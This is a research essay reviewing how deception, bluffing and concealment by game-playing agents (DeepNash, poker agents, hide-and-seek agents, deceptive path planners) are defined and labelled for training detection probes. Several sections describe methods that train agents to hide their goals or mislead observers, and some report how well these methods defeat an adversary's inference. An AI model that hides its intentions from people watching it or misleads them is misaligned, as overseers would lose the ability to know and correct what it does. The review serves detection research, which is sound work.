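Before giving examples of DeepNash's play, Perolat and colleagues write that they use words such as "deception" and "bluffing" for convenience, to describe the behaviour as a human observer might naturally interpret it. According to Popular Science's *Here’s how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego*, the researchers also think that such terms may refer to mental states that DeepNash cannot have.

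Ward and colleagues argue for using words such as "intends" anyway. Researchers who avoid them tend to write that a system acts "as if" it were pursuing an incentive, which is unclear. A behavioural definition of "intends" gives the word a precise meaning that researchers can test and ordinary readers can follow. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts the same definition and stresses that it concerns behaviour, not mental states. But it applies the definition to the algorithm's design, so an outcome counts as intended if the algorithm was structured as it is in order to cause that outcome. By that standard, DeepNash's bluffs would probably not be intentional, because its designers were aiming for an equilibrium and bluffing was a by-product.

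Ward and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan's warning against describing AI systems with words such as "believes" and "intends". They also acknowledge that any of the many systems that adapt when their environment changes could count as having intentions under their behavioural definition. To most readers, "DeepNash intended to deceive" suggests that the program considered what its opponent would think, which the definition does not require.

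Some agents come closer to aiming at deception. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* describes agents that model how an observer will interpret their actions, and choose actions that reveal less or point to the wrong conclusion. Misleading the observer is rewarded only through the payoffs it brings. It is reasonable to say that these agents aim to mislead, because they use the observer's expected inference to choose their actions.

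DeepNash's designers gave it no explicit model of its opponent and no search over future moves. However, its network receives the last 40 moves and what each player could infer from public information about the other's pieces. This includes which types each of DeepNash's hidden pieces could still be from the opponent's point of view. The network therefore has much of the information it would need to estimate the opponent's beliefs, but an observer cannot tell from its moves alone whether it does.

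## Counting bluffs in poker agents

Card-playing programs learned to bluff long before anyone tried to count their bluffs. In *Learning to Bluff*, Hurwitz and Marwala (2007) trained neural networks to play Lerpa, a card game in which four players each look at three cards and then stay in or drop out. They define a bluff as an action that misrepresents a player's cards and is intended to make opponents drop theirs. Their evidence is a single deal that the agents played repeatedly. An agent named Randy stayed in with a poor hand, and another named Roderick, which acted later and held a much better hand, dropped out. Randy kept losing to a third player and eventually learned to drop out, and Roderick then began to stay in.

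Roderick's change of behaviour suggests that Randy had been keeping Roderick out of the game, but it doesn't show that Randy stayed in for that reason. Randy gave up the play after losing with it often enough, so the "bluff" may have been a mistake that training had not yet removed.

The poker programs that beat professionals bluffed as a by-product of aiming for equilibrium. Libratus defeated top players of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this as a shock to the poker community, which had watched a program lose in 2015. Pluribus did the same at a six-player table in 2019. Researchers judged these programs mainly by how much they won and how hard they were to exploit. *Bluffing tendencies in Leduc Hold’em* (Začiragić, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, examined bluffing itself, and a larger study followed.

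### Two agents and two detectors

That study is the work of Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025), in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*. It compares two agents that learn in very different ways:

- A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates how much each action will earn from the current position. It takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from some random exploration during training.
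- Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) works through the possible continuations of the game many times. At each decision it adds up how much more it would have earned from each action, and then chooses actions in proportion to these regrets. When both players learn this way in a two-player zero-sum game, their average policies approach an equilibrium.

Leduc hold'em usually has six cards, but the study uses a full deck of 52. Each player gets one private card and bets, the dealer reveals a public card, and the players bet again. A private card that matches the rank of the public card makes a pair, which beats any unpaired card. Otherwise the higher card wins, with suits breaking ties. Raises are 2 chips in the first round and 4 in the second. The agents trained against each other for 100,000 games, then played another 100,000 in which the researchers counted bluffs.

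Both detectors score a hand as four times the rank of the private card, plus a number for its suit, plus 1,000 for a pair. The threshold detector flags any raise made with a score of 32 or less, which means an unpaired card below a ten. This cutoff fits if a two has rank 0 and the suits are numbered from 1 to 4, so that the nine of spades scores 32. A bluff counts as successful if the opponent folds immediately.

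The statistical detector comes from a formal definition. An agent that holds hand h and takes action a is bluffing if

s(h) < E[s(h′)] and u(h, a) > u(h, passive).

Here s is the strength of a hand, E[s(h′)] is the average strength an observer would expect after seeing the action, and u is the average payoff from an action. The passive alternative is a check or a call. The agent must therefore hold a weaker hand than its action suggests and earn more from the action than from the passive alternative.

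Full beliefs for every position would have taken too much computation, so the code departs from this definition in several ways. It replaces the observer's beliefs with the mean and standard deviation of the hands that took the action in that kind of position. It handles pairs and unpaired cards separately, and counts a hand as misrepresented if it falls at least half a standard deviation below its group's mean. But if more than 70% of the raises come from pairs, every unpaired raise counts. It uses payoffs from play in place of u.

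Using the record of play is reasonable, since an observer who knew the agent's policy would form much the same beliefs. Some programs compute such beliefs as they play. Začiragić describes how ReBeL, a poker program from 2020, bases its decisions on the probabilities of the hidden cards given what both players know.

The separate treatment of pairs is harder to defend. A player whose card pairs the public card can lose only to a card of the same rank and a higher suit, which is at most two of the 50 cards the opponent might hold. Yet the rule can count a raise with this almost unbeatable hand as a bluff, because the hand may be low compared with other pairs and the raise will nearly always earn more than a call.

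Using the payoff from each hand instead of an average is also risky. In the one-bet game, the queen's bet earns more than a check only when player 2 folds, so a labeller who used each hand's payoff would count the bet as a bluff only in those hands and would find that every bluff succeeds. The distortion would be milder in Leduc, because a raise can be called and still win.

### What the detectors counted

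CFR attempted more bluffs than DQN under both detectors. The statistical detector counted fewer bluffs than the threshold detector for both agents. The table gives the success rates and the ranks at which attempts were most common.

| | CFR | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, threshold detector | 36% | 34% |
| Success rate, statistical detector | 37% | 39% |
| Commonest ranks, threshold detector | 7–9 | 4–5 |
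| Commonest ranks, statistical detector | 5–7 | 5–6 |

Začiragić and colleagues take the similar success rates as a sign that the two agents had become about equally competent. But the rates are little evidence of the quality of the labels, because the opponent can't see the raiser's card and so, in any given position, folds to a bluff about as often as to an honest raise. Flagging raises at random would give a similar success rate, as long as the flagged raises came from the same mix of positions. The mix matters because both agents mostly called flagged raises before the public card appeared and mostly folded to them afterwards.

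The choice of detector also affects which hands the agents appear to bluff with. The study concludes that CFR tends to bluff with middling hands and DQN with weaker ones. That contrast is clear under the threshold detector but nearly vanishes under the statistical one, where bluffing peaks at 5–7 for CFR and 5–6 for DQN.

Part of CFR's peak at 7–9 may not be bluffing. Before the public card appears, a nine outranks 28 of the other 51 cards, so it is better than the average hand. Under a fixed cut-off at ten, every raise with a nine counts as a bluff.

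Anyone who wants to train a probe needs to know how often the two detectors flag the same raise, but the paper gives only each detector's total. If one detector flagged 1,000 raises and the other 600, they could share anywhere from none to 600. The smaller set need not lie inside the larger one, because the statistical rule can flag pairs and cards above a nine, which the threshold rule never flags.

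Začiragić and colleagues suggest that CFR bluffed more because it is designed to approach equilibrium and so has to remain unpredictable. This explanation is less certain because their version of CFR learned by treating DQN's actions as given, not by playing against itself, and they acknowledge that training was too short to guarantee equilibrium play. A higher bluff count also doesn't by itself show that an agent is closer to equilibrium. In the one-bet game, for example, an agent that bets more than half its queens is bluffing too often.

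The earlier thesis reported the opposite result, with DQN bluffing far more than CFR. It used the six-card game, 10,000 training games and only a threshold rule, which counted any raise with an unpaired jack or queen as a bluff. Most of the bluffs in the thesis were raises with a queen, although a queen is an exactly average hand in that game before the public card appears. It beats two of the five remaining cards, ties with one and loses to two.

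The thesis's charts are also inconsistent. They show about 44,000 bluffs by DQN but only about 19,000 responses to them, and about 44,000 responses to bluffs by CFR. The agents' names may have been swapped in one set of charts, so the reversal may not be real.

### Missed bluffs and honest bets

Even a perfect implementation of the formal definition would mislabel simple cases. Betting with the queen in the one-bet game is the standard example of a bluff, yet the definition excludes it. The bet meets the first condition, because two-thirds of bets come from aces. But the definition also requires the bet to earn more than a check, and at equilibrium the two earn the same.

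Away from equilibrium, the label, like the gain label, depends on how often the opponent calls. Allowing ties would include the equilibrium bluff but still exclude bluffs that lose money, which players do make.

A researcher might instead take u from the agent's own estimates. But DQN raises only when its estimate for a raise is at least as high as its estimate for a call, so nearly every raise would meet the condition.

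The condition on hand strength has the opposite fault of flagging honest bets. Suppose an agent bets equally often with hands of strength 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and weaker hands call often enough to make all three bets profitable. The average is 0.8, so the hand of strength 0.6 counts as misrepresented, and because betting it earns more than checking, the bet counts as a bluff under the definition. The code's margin of half a standard deviation only lowers the cut-off to about 0.72, which is still above 0.6. Whenever an agent takes the same action with hands of different strengths, at least one of them must be below the average, so the condition will find misrepresentation even in an agent that never bluffs.

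The label has some justification, because an opponent who estimates a 0.6 hand at 0.8 does overestimate it. But the opponent mainly needs to know whether its own hand is better, and an honest bet with a 0.6 hand can make the opponent more likely to judge that correctly.

*Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (2025) uses a better comparison. It defines a bluff as a bet or raise made to win the pot through folds, with a hand that is probably weaker than the hands that would call. In the one-bet game, only a king can call, so betting a queen is a bluff and betting an ace is not, however often player 2 calls. Betting the hand of strength 0.6 is a bluff only if most of the hands that call are stronger. The comparison fails when no hand ever calls, as with the altered deck of three aces to every queen, where player 2 always folds.

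### Labels from the cards alone

Very small games allow a simpler rule. *Skill Issue* (2026), which analyses language models playing Kuhn's three-card poker, counts any bet with the jack as a bluff. This is hard to dispute, because the jack is the lowest card and can never win a showdown. But the rule does not label bets with the queen, and one of the models, Gemma, bet its queens between 42% and 63% of the time, depending on the language of the prompt. *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) counts bets with either a jack or a queen as bluffs in a three-player version that adds a fourth card, an ace.

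Counting bluffs in larger games requires a measure of how weak a hand is. In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) had seven language models play 1,000 hands of Texas hold'em, in which players combine two private cards with up to five shared ones. They count a bet or raise as a bluff attempt if some shared cards are already on the table and the hand has less than a 35% chance of winning. The effect of a fixed cut-off like this depends on the number of players. With three equally strong hands in play, each wins a third of the time, so an average hand would count as weak.

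Singla and colleagues also argue that actions alone aren't enough to tell deliberate bluffs from accidental aggression with a weak hand. So they have another language model read the player's written reasoning and judge whether it shows that the player knew its hand was weak. This knowledge is some evidence of a bluff, but a player can know its hand is weak and bet for another reason. The samples are also small. Grok, which had the highest bluffing score, made only six attempts, and the researchers want at least 20 for full confidence. Agents such as DQN and CFR produce no written reasoning to judge.

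These difficulties disappear when a game includes statements. In the card game *Bluff*, players put cards face down and announce their rank. *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses this game to study deception in language models because a false announcement is an exact label for deception.

### Weak hands that may improve

A semi-bluff is a bet with a hand that is weak now but could become strong when more cards appear. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) classes it as a kind of bluff. The usual example is a bet by a player who has four hearts and needs a fifth for a flush. Nine hearts remain, so the player completes the flush about 35% of the time with two shared cards to come, and about 20% with one.

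A flush draw can fall on either side of the 35% cut-off in *Poker Arena*. With two cards to come, the chance of completing the flush is almost exactly 35%, so any other way of winning puts the hand above the cut-off. If the next card doesn't help, the same hand drops well below it. Two bets made with the same cards and for much the same reason can therefore get different labels.

A small change to the one-bet game shows what is different about a semi-bluff. Suppose that after the betting, the queen has a chance w of improving enough to beat the king. A check then earns an average of 2w chips. If player 2 calls with probability c, a bet earns

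2(1 − c) + c × [4w − 2(1 − w)] = 2 − 4c + 6wc.

The table shows how many more chips player 1 earns by betting than by checking. The ace behaves like a hand that always wins.

| Hand | Player 2 always folds | Calls half the time | Always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen that can't improve | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Queen that improves 20% of the time | +1.6 | +0.2 | −1.2 |
| Queen that improves 50% of the time | +1 | +0.5 | 0 |
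| Ace | 0 | +1 | +2 |

If player 2 keeps calling half the time, the statistical definition counts the semi-bluff as a bluff but not the pure bluff, because only the semi-bluff earns more than a check. That is the wrong way round for a label of deception. (In the new game's equilibrium, with w at 20%, player 2 would call about 57% of the time, and the semi-bluff would earn the same as a check too.)

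The last column suggests a better label, which is whether a bet depends on folds. A bet depends on folds if it would do worse than a check against an opponent who always called. The queen's bet depends on them entirely, the 20% semi-bluff depends on them somewhat less, and the dependence ends when the queen improves half the time. A researcher could record the degree of dependence as a number instead of deciding where bluffing stops. The honest bet with a hand of strength 0.6 does not depend on folds, at least if the opponent's hand is equally likely to have any strength from 0 to 1, because the bet would then win 60% of the time.

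Leduc hold'em is a poor game for studying semi-bluffs. In the 52-card version, a private card of any rank pairs the public card only about 6% of the time, compared with 20% in the six-card game. Neither of the study's detectors accounts for the chance of pairing.

### Strong hands that look weak

Slow-playing means checking or calling with a strong hand to draw bets from weaker ones, and it can be part of an equilibrium. For example, in a three-player game in *Quantized Poker* (2009), the last player often tries to steal the pot with a low card. The other two sometimes pass with high cards to trap this player, and about 28% of the time at least one of them is doing so. Both Leduc detectors look only at raises, so they miss every case of slow-playing.

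To label slow-plays, a detector could reverse the strength condition and flag a check with a hand stronger than the average checking hand. *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy* (Ganzfried and Chiswick, 2019) describes a game that could test this. Each of two players gets a card from 1 to 10, with all values equally likely. Player 1 can check or bet, and player 2 can bet after a check. In the paper's equilibrium, player 1 always bets a 9, bets a 2 half the time and checks everything else. Betting the 2 is a bluff, and checking the 10 is a slow-play.

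The average card behind a check is about 5.3, so a reversed strength condition would flag checks with a 6, 7 or 8 as well as the 10, even though checking with a middling card is ordinary caution.

Labelling by the change in player 2's beliefs works better, but only if the label concerns the right fact. The table compares beliefs about player 1's exact card with beliefs about whether that card is at least a 9. Each entry is the probability that player 2 assigns to the truth.

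| Card and action | Exact card, before | Exact card, after | At least a 9 or not, before | At least a 9 or not, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, bet | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 9, bet | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 10, check | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Every one of these actions, even the bluff, raises the probability of the exact card player 1 holds, because player 1 bets with only two of the ten cards. The bluff and the slow-play mislead about whether the card is at least a 9, while the honest bet informs. Checks with cards from 1 to 8 also inform, since they raise the probability of a card below 9 from 0.80 to 0.88. On this question, the label therefore applies to exactly the two moves that a poker player would call deceptive.

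The labels work well here partly because the cutoff of 9 matches the way player 1 plays. If the cutoff were 8, an ordinary check with an 8 would also count as a slow-play, because it would lower the probability that the card is at least an 8 from 0.30 to about 0.24. A labeller who chooses the cutoff after studying the agent's policy can make the labels look better than they would on a new agent.

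## Concealment in hide-and-seek and other games of hiding

In some games an agent can keep out of sight, whereas a poker player acts in full view of the opponent and reveals something even by checking. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) borrows a distinction from the military strategists Bell and Whaley, who divide deception into "showing the false" (simulation) and "hiding the true" (dissimulation). In the paper's example, an escort driver in Paris has three possible destinations. The driver can hide the real one by taking a route that makes some progress towards all three. Heading straight for a wrong destination and turning off late would show a false one.

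The difference between showing something false and hiding something true matters for labelling because the first aims to give an observer a false belief, while the second may only keep the observer from learning the truth.

### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

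A game lasts 240 time steps. The first 40% is a preparation phase, in which the seekers can't move and no agent receives a reward. After that, the hiders receive +1 when all of them are hidden and −1 when a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. An agent sees only the objects and other agents that are within a 135-degree cone in front of it and not blocked from view. Thirty range sensors also measure distances all around the agent. Agents receive no reward for touching the boxes or ramps.

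Six strategies emerged as the agents trained against each other:

1. Hiders run away and get behind walls or objects, and seekers chase them.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders use the preparation phase to push boxes together or against walls, lock them, and shelter inside.
3. Some 75 million games later, seekers drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in.
4. Within another 10 million games, hiders move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there.
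5. After 380 million games in total, seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter, because the simulation lets an agent drag a box while standing on it.
6. Hiders lock every box they can before building their shelter.

### Beliefs and barriers

One way to tell whether a hider's tactic works through seekers' beliefs is to ask whether it would still work if the seekers knew exactly where the hiders were. Hiding behind a wall would not, because those seekers could walk round it. A seeker who doesn't know where the hiders are is uncertain, but not necessarily mistaken.

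A sealed shelter would still work against seekers who knew where the hiders were, because seekers earn their reward by seeing hiders and locked boxes would still block their view. The shelter may even reveal where the hiders are, because a closed ring of boxes is an obvious place to look. Locking the ramps and boxes would also work against informed seekers, because it removes the tools they need to get in. In Sobel's terms, none of this is a charade, because the hiders would do the same against an opponent who knew everything. A label based on the seekers' losses would nonetheless count a good shelter as highly deceptive.

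The clearest case of seekers losing without being deceived comes from a variant in which hiders guard food that the seekers want to eat. The hiders learned to push the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and trap them there with boxes, although Baker and colleagues had expected them to build a large fort around the food. The seekers lost a great deal because they were trapped, not because they believed anything false.

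None of the six strategies involves showing the false. An empty shelter built as a decoy would do so, but the hiders have little reason to build one when a real shelter protects them. A hider also cannot help its team by showing itself to lure the seekers away, because the whole team loses its reward when a seeker sees any member.

Baker and colleagues tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. These measurements show when hiders learned to build, but not what seekers believed. In one test of something like belief, an agent watched six boxes move left or right until a wall hid them, and a small classifier then predicted from the agent's memory how many had gone each way. The agent's network stayed frozen, so the classifier worked much like a probe. It did best on agents from the running-and-chasing stage, and later agents lost the ability to track the boxes. Perhaps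 tracking unseen objects mattered less once hiders had shelters, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### A hider with four hiding places

A belief label for hiding has to account for the hider's movements, which can make a true belief false. If a hider moves from a cupboard to under a bed, a seeker who correctly believed it was in the cupboard is now wrong, even though the seeker's belief hasn't changed. It is easier to hold the hider's location fixed and compare the actions it could take there.

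Suppose a hider is equally likely to be in any of four cupboards. Half the time it leaves every door shut, whichever cupboard it is in. The other half of the time it leaves one door ajar, choosing its own with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. It could also step into view, but never does. By Bayes' rule, a seeker who knows this policy and sees one door ajar gives that cupboard a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1.

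The table compares three tests: the prior, Sobel's definition, and a test by the planning researchers Masters and Sardina, which Liu and colleagues describe. Under the third test, a step is deceptive if the observer finds the real goal no more likely than some other goal. Here, the real goal is the hider's cupboard.

| Hider's action | Probability of the true cupboard | Below the prior | Masters and Sardina's test | Sobel's definition |
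|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps into view | 1 | No | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |
| Leaves its own door ajar | 0.7 | No | Not deceptive | Deceptive |
| Leaves every door shut | 0.25 | No | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Leaves another door ajar | 0.1 | Yes | Deceptive | Deceptive |

Only the last action shows the false. Leaving every door shut hides the true, and the seeker's belief stays exactly where it was. Sobel's definition still applies, because stepping into view would have revealed everything:

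(1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) = ¼ × (1, 0, 0, 0) + ¾ × (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

Even the careless hider that leaves its own door ajar counts as deceptive. Sobel's stricter category, strong deception, doesn't narrow the set of deceptive actions either. The line that defines strong deception ends at certainty of the truth, and the hider could make the seeker certain by stepping into view. Every other action in the table is therefore strongly deceptive too.

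A hider can almost always show itself, so nearly every successful hide counts as deceptive under this label, except when the seeker already knows where the hider is, as with an obvious shelter. A probe trained on this label could therefore score well by detecting little more than whether the agent is out of sight.

The labeller could drop "steps into view" from the comparison on the grounds that no competent hider would do it. Shutting every door would still be deceptive, because the true cupboard would have had a probability of 0.7 if the hider had left its own door ajar. If the labeller also dropped "leaves its own door ajar", shutting every door would no longer count as deceptive. The label for the most ordinary kind of hiding would then depend on how careless an alternative the labeller was willing to consider.

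The seeker's own search also changes the prior. A seeker who has found two of four cupboards empty gives the correct one a probability of 1/2, even though the hider has done nothing. The baseline should therefore be the seeker's belief just before the hider's move, not at the start of the game.

### When silence deceives

Sobel calls the definition "agnostic" about silence. Silence that doesn't change the receiver's prior beliefs, such as leaving every door shut, is deceptive whenever the sender could have brought those beliefs closer to the truth.

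Sobel's example of partial disclosure comes from games where a sender can hold back evidence but can't make false claims. Telling only part of the truth can be the only equilibrium in such games, for example when the receiver can't be sure that the sender knows anything, because a sender who says little may not know much.

A hider can keep out of sight but can't appear where it isn't, much as a seller might be able to withhold proof of a car's condition but not fake it. The owner of a flawless car gains by proving that it is flawless, so buyers usually treat a seller's silence as a sign of faults. A hider, however, loses by showing itself wherever it is, so staying out of sight doesn't make any one hiding place more likely than another.

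If the seekers have boxed in a hider so that it cannot show itself, it would not be deceiving them by staying hidden, because it has no available action that would reveal more. A Stratego player who leaves a piece unmoved does have such an action if moving the piece would show the opponent that it isn't a bomb.

This is a reasonable account of responsibility for someone's ignorance. It is less useful as a single label for deception, because it groups a child who stays quiet behind a sofa with one who leaves a false trail. This is another reason to record withholding and misleading separately.

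### Training agents to reveal or hide their goals

Concealment can be part of an agent's training. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent called Alice that knew which of several goals would earn a reward. A second agent, Bob, would later have to work out the goal by watching Alice. Alice trained alone, without any model of Bob, to maximise

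average reward + β × I,

where I is the information that Alice's actions carry about the goal. A positive β rewards Alice for revealing the goal, and a negative β penalises it.

To calculate I, write π_g(a | s) for the probability that Alice takes action a in position s when the goal is g, and π₀(a | s) for the average of these probabilities over all goals. Then

I = average of Σ π_g(a | s) log₂ [π_g(a | s) / π₀(a | s)],

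where the sum runs over actions and the average over goals and the positions Alice visits. The sum measures how far Alice's behaviour with one goal departs from its usual habits. If Alice goes left for one goal and right for another that is equally likely, each direction has an average probability of 1/2 and the action carries log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit, enough to identify the goal. If Alice goes up in both cases, the action carries none.

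In the first experiment, the goals were the top two corners of a 5-by-5 grid. When training rewarded Alice for revealing information about its goal, Alice moved sideways towards the goal at once. When training penalised this, Alice went up as far as possible before turning, which hid the goal without lengthening the route. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when Alice revealed it.

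In the second experiment, Alice had to take a longer route to hide her goal. She could pick up a key that opened only one door, which revealed her goal, or go further for a master key that opened both. When she was penalized for revealing information about her goal, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs. Bob then beat or tied her to the right door much less than half the time, compared with nearly always when she took the direct route.

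A penalty for revealing information needs to be combined with a task. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) points out that an agent whose only objective is to hide its goal may do nothing.

### Information doesn't measure falsehood

Suppose Alice always starts towards the wrong corner, going left when the goal is on the right and vice versa. Alice's first move still carries 1 bit, as an honest one would. An observer who knew the policy could always infer the goal from that move, but one who expected Alice to head straight for the goal would always be wrong. *I* measures how much an observer could learn from the actions, not whether they point the wrong way.

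In the one-bet game, I is about 0.31 bits. The ace contributes an average of 0.42 bits and the queen 0.21, so neither card looks deceptive, even though betting with the queen misleads. The queen's figure is the average of +1 bit for checking, which reveals the card, and −0.58 bits for betting. These averages are never negative for any card or goal, so they can't show that some actions mislead.

A label for single decisions should therefore use the term inside the sum, log₂ [π_g(a | s) / π₀(a | s)]. For an observer who knows the policy, this equals the logarithm of its new probability for the truth divided by its old one. An earlier method called Bayesian Belief Manipulation rewards agents in much this way, as Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, explain. In games where players have secret roles, it estimates what an observer believes about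 the agent's role and uses the negative of this logarithm as an extra reward. The cupboard example would give these rewards, in bits:

| Hider's action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Leaves its own door ajar | −1.5 |
| Leaves every door shut | 0 |
| Leaves another door ajar | +1.3 |

Hiding that reveals nothing scores zero, and laying a false trail scores above zero. The measure depends on getting the observer's beliefs right, and it ignores how the observer spreads the remaining probability over the false possibilities.

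### Recent work on concealment

A decoy differs from ambiguity in how the observer's belief is spread over the possible goals. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) plans paths for a robot whose goal should be recognisable to friendly observers but not to hostile ones. Its decoy score is the probability that an observer gives to a chosen false goal, averaged over the path with more weight on the early part. Its ambiguity score is higher when the real goal looks about as likely as the others. A third score, illegibility, is one minus the probability of the real goal, averaged in the same way, and it does not distinguish the two strategies. If the real goal's probability stays at 0.2, illegibility is 0.8 whether the observer splits the rest evenly between two false goals or puts it all on one.

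Yammanuru and colleagues set the probability of the real goal to 0 when the observer has seen nothing, so an agent that stays out of sight gets the best possible illegibility score, 1. This treats an observer who knows nothing as if they had ruled out the real goal. With three equally likely goals, an observer who had seen nothing should give the real one a probability of 1/3, and staying unseen would score only 0.67. The decoy path in one of their tests scored 0.73, so this change could rank the decoy path above staying unseen.

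Concealment can also wear off as an observer learns. Liu and colleagues designed an agent that picks, from the actions that make progress towards its real goal, the one that leaves an observer's probabilities most evenly spread across the possible goals. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this agent against a neural network that learned from each journey. The network had to guess which of five possible goals was the real one from roughly the first half of the path. The agent hid its goal well at first, because the network had trained only on honest paths. The concealment faded over the course of 400 journeys, because the agent's routes were largely fixed and the network learned to recognise them. An unusual route no longer hides the goal once the observer knows that the agent takes it only when heading for that goal.

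Cao and colleagues' own agent kept changing its routes by adjusting its policy after every journey. Every two journeys, it also updated the starting point for those adjustments to anticipate how the observer would learn. It kept the probability the observer assigned to the real goal lower than the other methods did, but its paths were slightly longer. Its training objective mixed both of Bell and Whaley's categories. One part rewarded a low probability for the real goal, which a decoy can achieve, and another rewarded beliefs spread evenly over all the goals. A concealment score from such an agent would not show which of the two it had learned.

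Sane and colleagues trained agents to value their effect on observers' beliefs only for the task reward it brought. The same method can teach an agent to reveal its role to allies or hide it from enemies. It outperformed both ordinary reinforcement learning and Bayesian Belief Manipulation, most clearly in games that mix cooperation with competition. Because the training does not reward deception as such, a labeller would have to work out afterwards which actions concealed, which misled and which informed.

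*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) uses a robot version of hide-and-seek in which the hider privately follows one of a known set of routes or strategies, and the seeker has to infer which one from partial observations. A label for the hider's strategy, unlike one for its location, has a true answer that stays fixed throughout the game. A labeller could then check whether each movement made the real strategy look less likely, and whether it made one particular false strategy look more likely.

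## Feints and disguised pieces in strategy games

A feint misleads an opponent about what the agent will do next. In poker and hide-and-seek, the hidden fact already exists when the agent acts, and the simulator records it. But when an army marches west to cover an attack in the east, the game state records the army's position and may not record where it will go next. The agent may not even have chosen a target. To label the march, a researcher first has to find some fact about the agent's plan to compare with the opponent's belief.

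### Two fronts

The economists Hendricks and McAfee avoid this problem by giving the attacker a private reason to prefer one target. In their model, as Sobel presents it, an attacker learns how much each of two fronts is worth and divides its force between them. The defender doesn't know the values or the division. It receives only a report pointing to one of the fronts, and the probability of each report depends on how the attacker divided its force. The defender then divides its own force.

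Let q be the value of the first front and 1 − q the value of the second. The attacker sends a share m of its force to the first front, and the defender sends an average share D. At each front the attacker earns the difference between the two forces, weighted by the front's value:

q(m − D) + (1 − q)[(1 − m) − (1 − D)] = (2q − 1)(m − D).

If the first front is worth more, the attacker wants a high m and a low D. But a larger attacking force is easier to notice, so raising m tends to raise D.

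A small version of the game shows why the attacker mixes open attacks with feints. Suppose that only one of two fronts has any value, with equal chances for each, and that the attacker must split its force 60–40. An open attack puts the larger force at the valuable front, and a feint puts it at the other. A scout correctly identifies the front with the larger force three-quarters of the time. The defender does best by dividing its force in proportion to the chance that each front is the valuable one. The last two columns give the attacker's average payoff.

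| Defender's force at the front the scout names | Open attack | Feint |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (best if the attacker never feints) | −0.025 | +0.025 |
| 70% (equilibrium) | 0 | 0 |
| 50% (best if the attacker feints half the time) | +0.1 | −0.1 |

In equilibrium, the attacker feints one time in ten. If the attacker never feinted, the defender would trust the scout so much that the attacker would gain by feinting. If the attacker feinted half the time, the scout's report would carry no information and feinting would waste troops.

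A feint lowers the average probability that the defender assigns to the valuable front from 0.5 to 0.4, while an open attack raises it to 0.6. Feints are therefore deceptive in Sobel's sense. They are also bluffs, because the attacker would never send its larger force to the worthless front if the defender knew which front that was. But they are not lies, since the attacker sends no signal with an accepted meaning.

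Those probabilities are averaged over the scout's possible reports, as Sobel suggests for noisy signals. The scout misreports a quarter of open attacks, and each misreport lowers the defender's probability for the valuable front to 0.3, just as a successful feint does. Because open attacks are nine times as common as feints, the scout's mistakes account for three-quarters of the occasions on which the defender is misled. If the label instead depended on the belief the defender actually reached, most of the cases it marked as deception would be scout errors.

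The two-front model is tractable because the value of each front is an ordinary hidden fact, like a card. Crawford's D-Day game, which Sobel discusses, has no such fact. When all its players are fully rational, the attacker picks a target at random. Sobel finds no deception in this case because the attacker's announcement changes no beliefs, and no bluff because the attacker has no private information.

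### Inferred goals and true goals

Another approach is to give the agent a goal and check what an observer infers from its behaviour. Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, use three definitions from earlier work:

- Diversionary deception: the observer's inference about the goal is wrong in any way.
- Targeted deception: the observer infers a particular false goal that the designer chose.
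- Equivocal deception: the observer finds the real goal and a chosen false goal equally likely.

A feint toward one flank is targeted deception. Equivocal deception is closer to concealment, since it leaves the real goal in the running.

Kim and colleagues tested diversionary, targeted and equivocal deception in a simulated computer network, where an adversary watched five agents and tried to identify the real one. The adversary used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain an agent's behaviour. In the tests with one real agent and a neural-network adversary, the adversary found the real agent in at least 99 of 100 runs when the agents did not try to deceive it. With suitable settings, diversionary deception cut this to 0, and targeted deception made the adversary choose the intended decoy in every run. Under equivocal deception, the adversary chose the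 real agent in 19 to 58 runs, depending on how heavily the training weighted deception, and the intended decoy in the rest. With the settings that Kim and colleagues highlight, each kind of deception reduced the reward by less than 2%.

These definitions compare the observer's conclusion only with the truth, so an observer who guesses wrongly whatever the agent does would make every policy diversionary. In one set of 100 experimental runs without deception, the adversary still picked a decoy once, and a researcher labelling runs one at a time would have to call that run deceptive. The definitions also apply to whole policies, while a probe needs labels for single decisions. The adversary in these experiments did not expect deception, and Kim and colleagues leave adversaries that do to future work.

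### What 240 people thought the agent was doing

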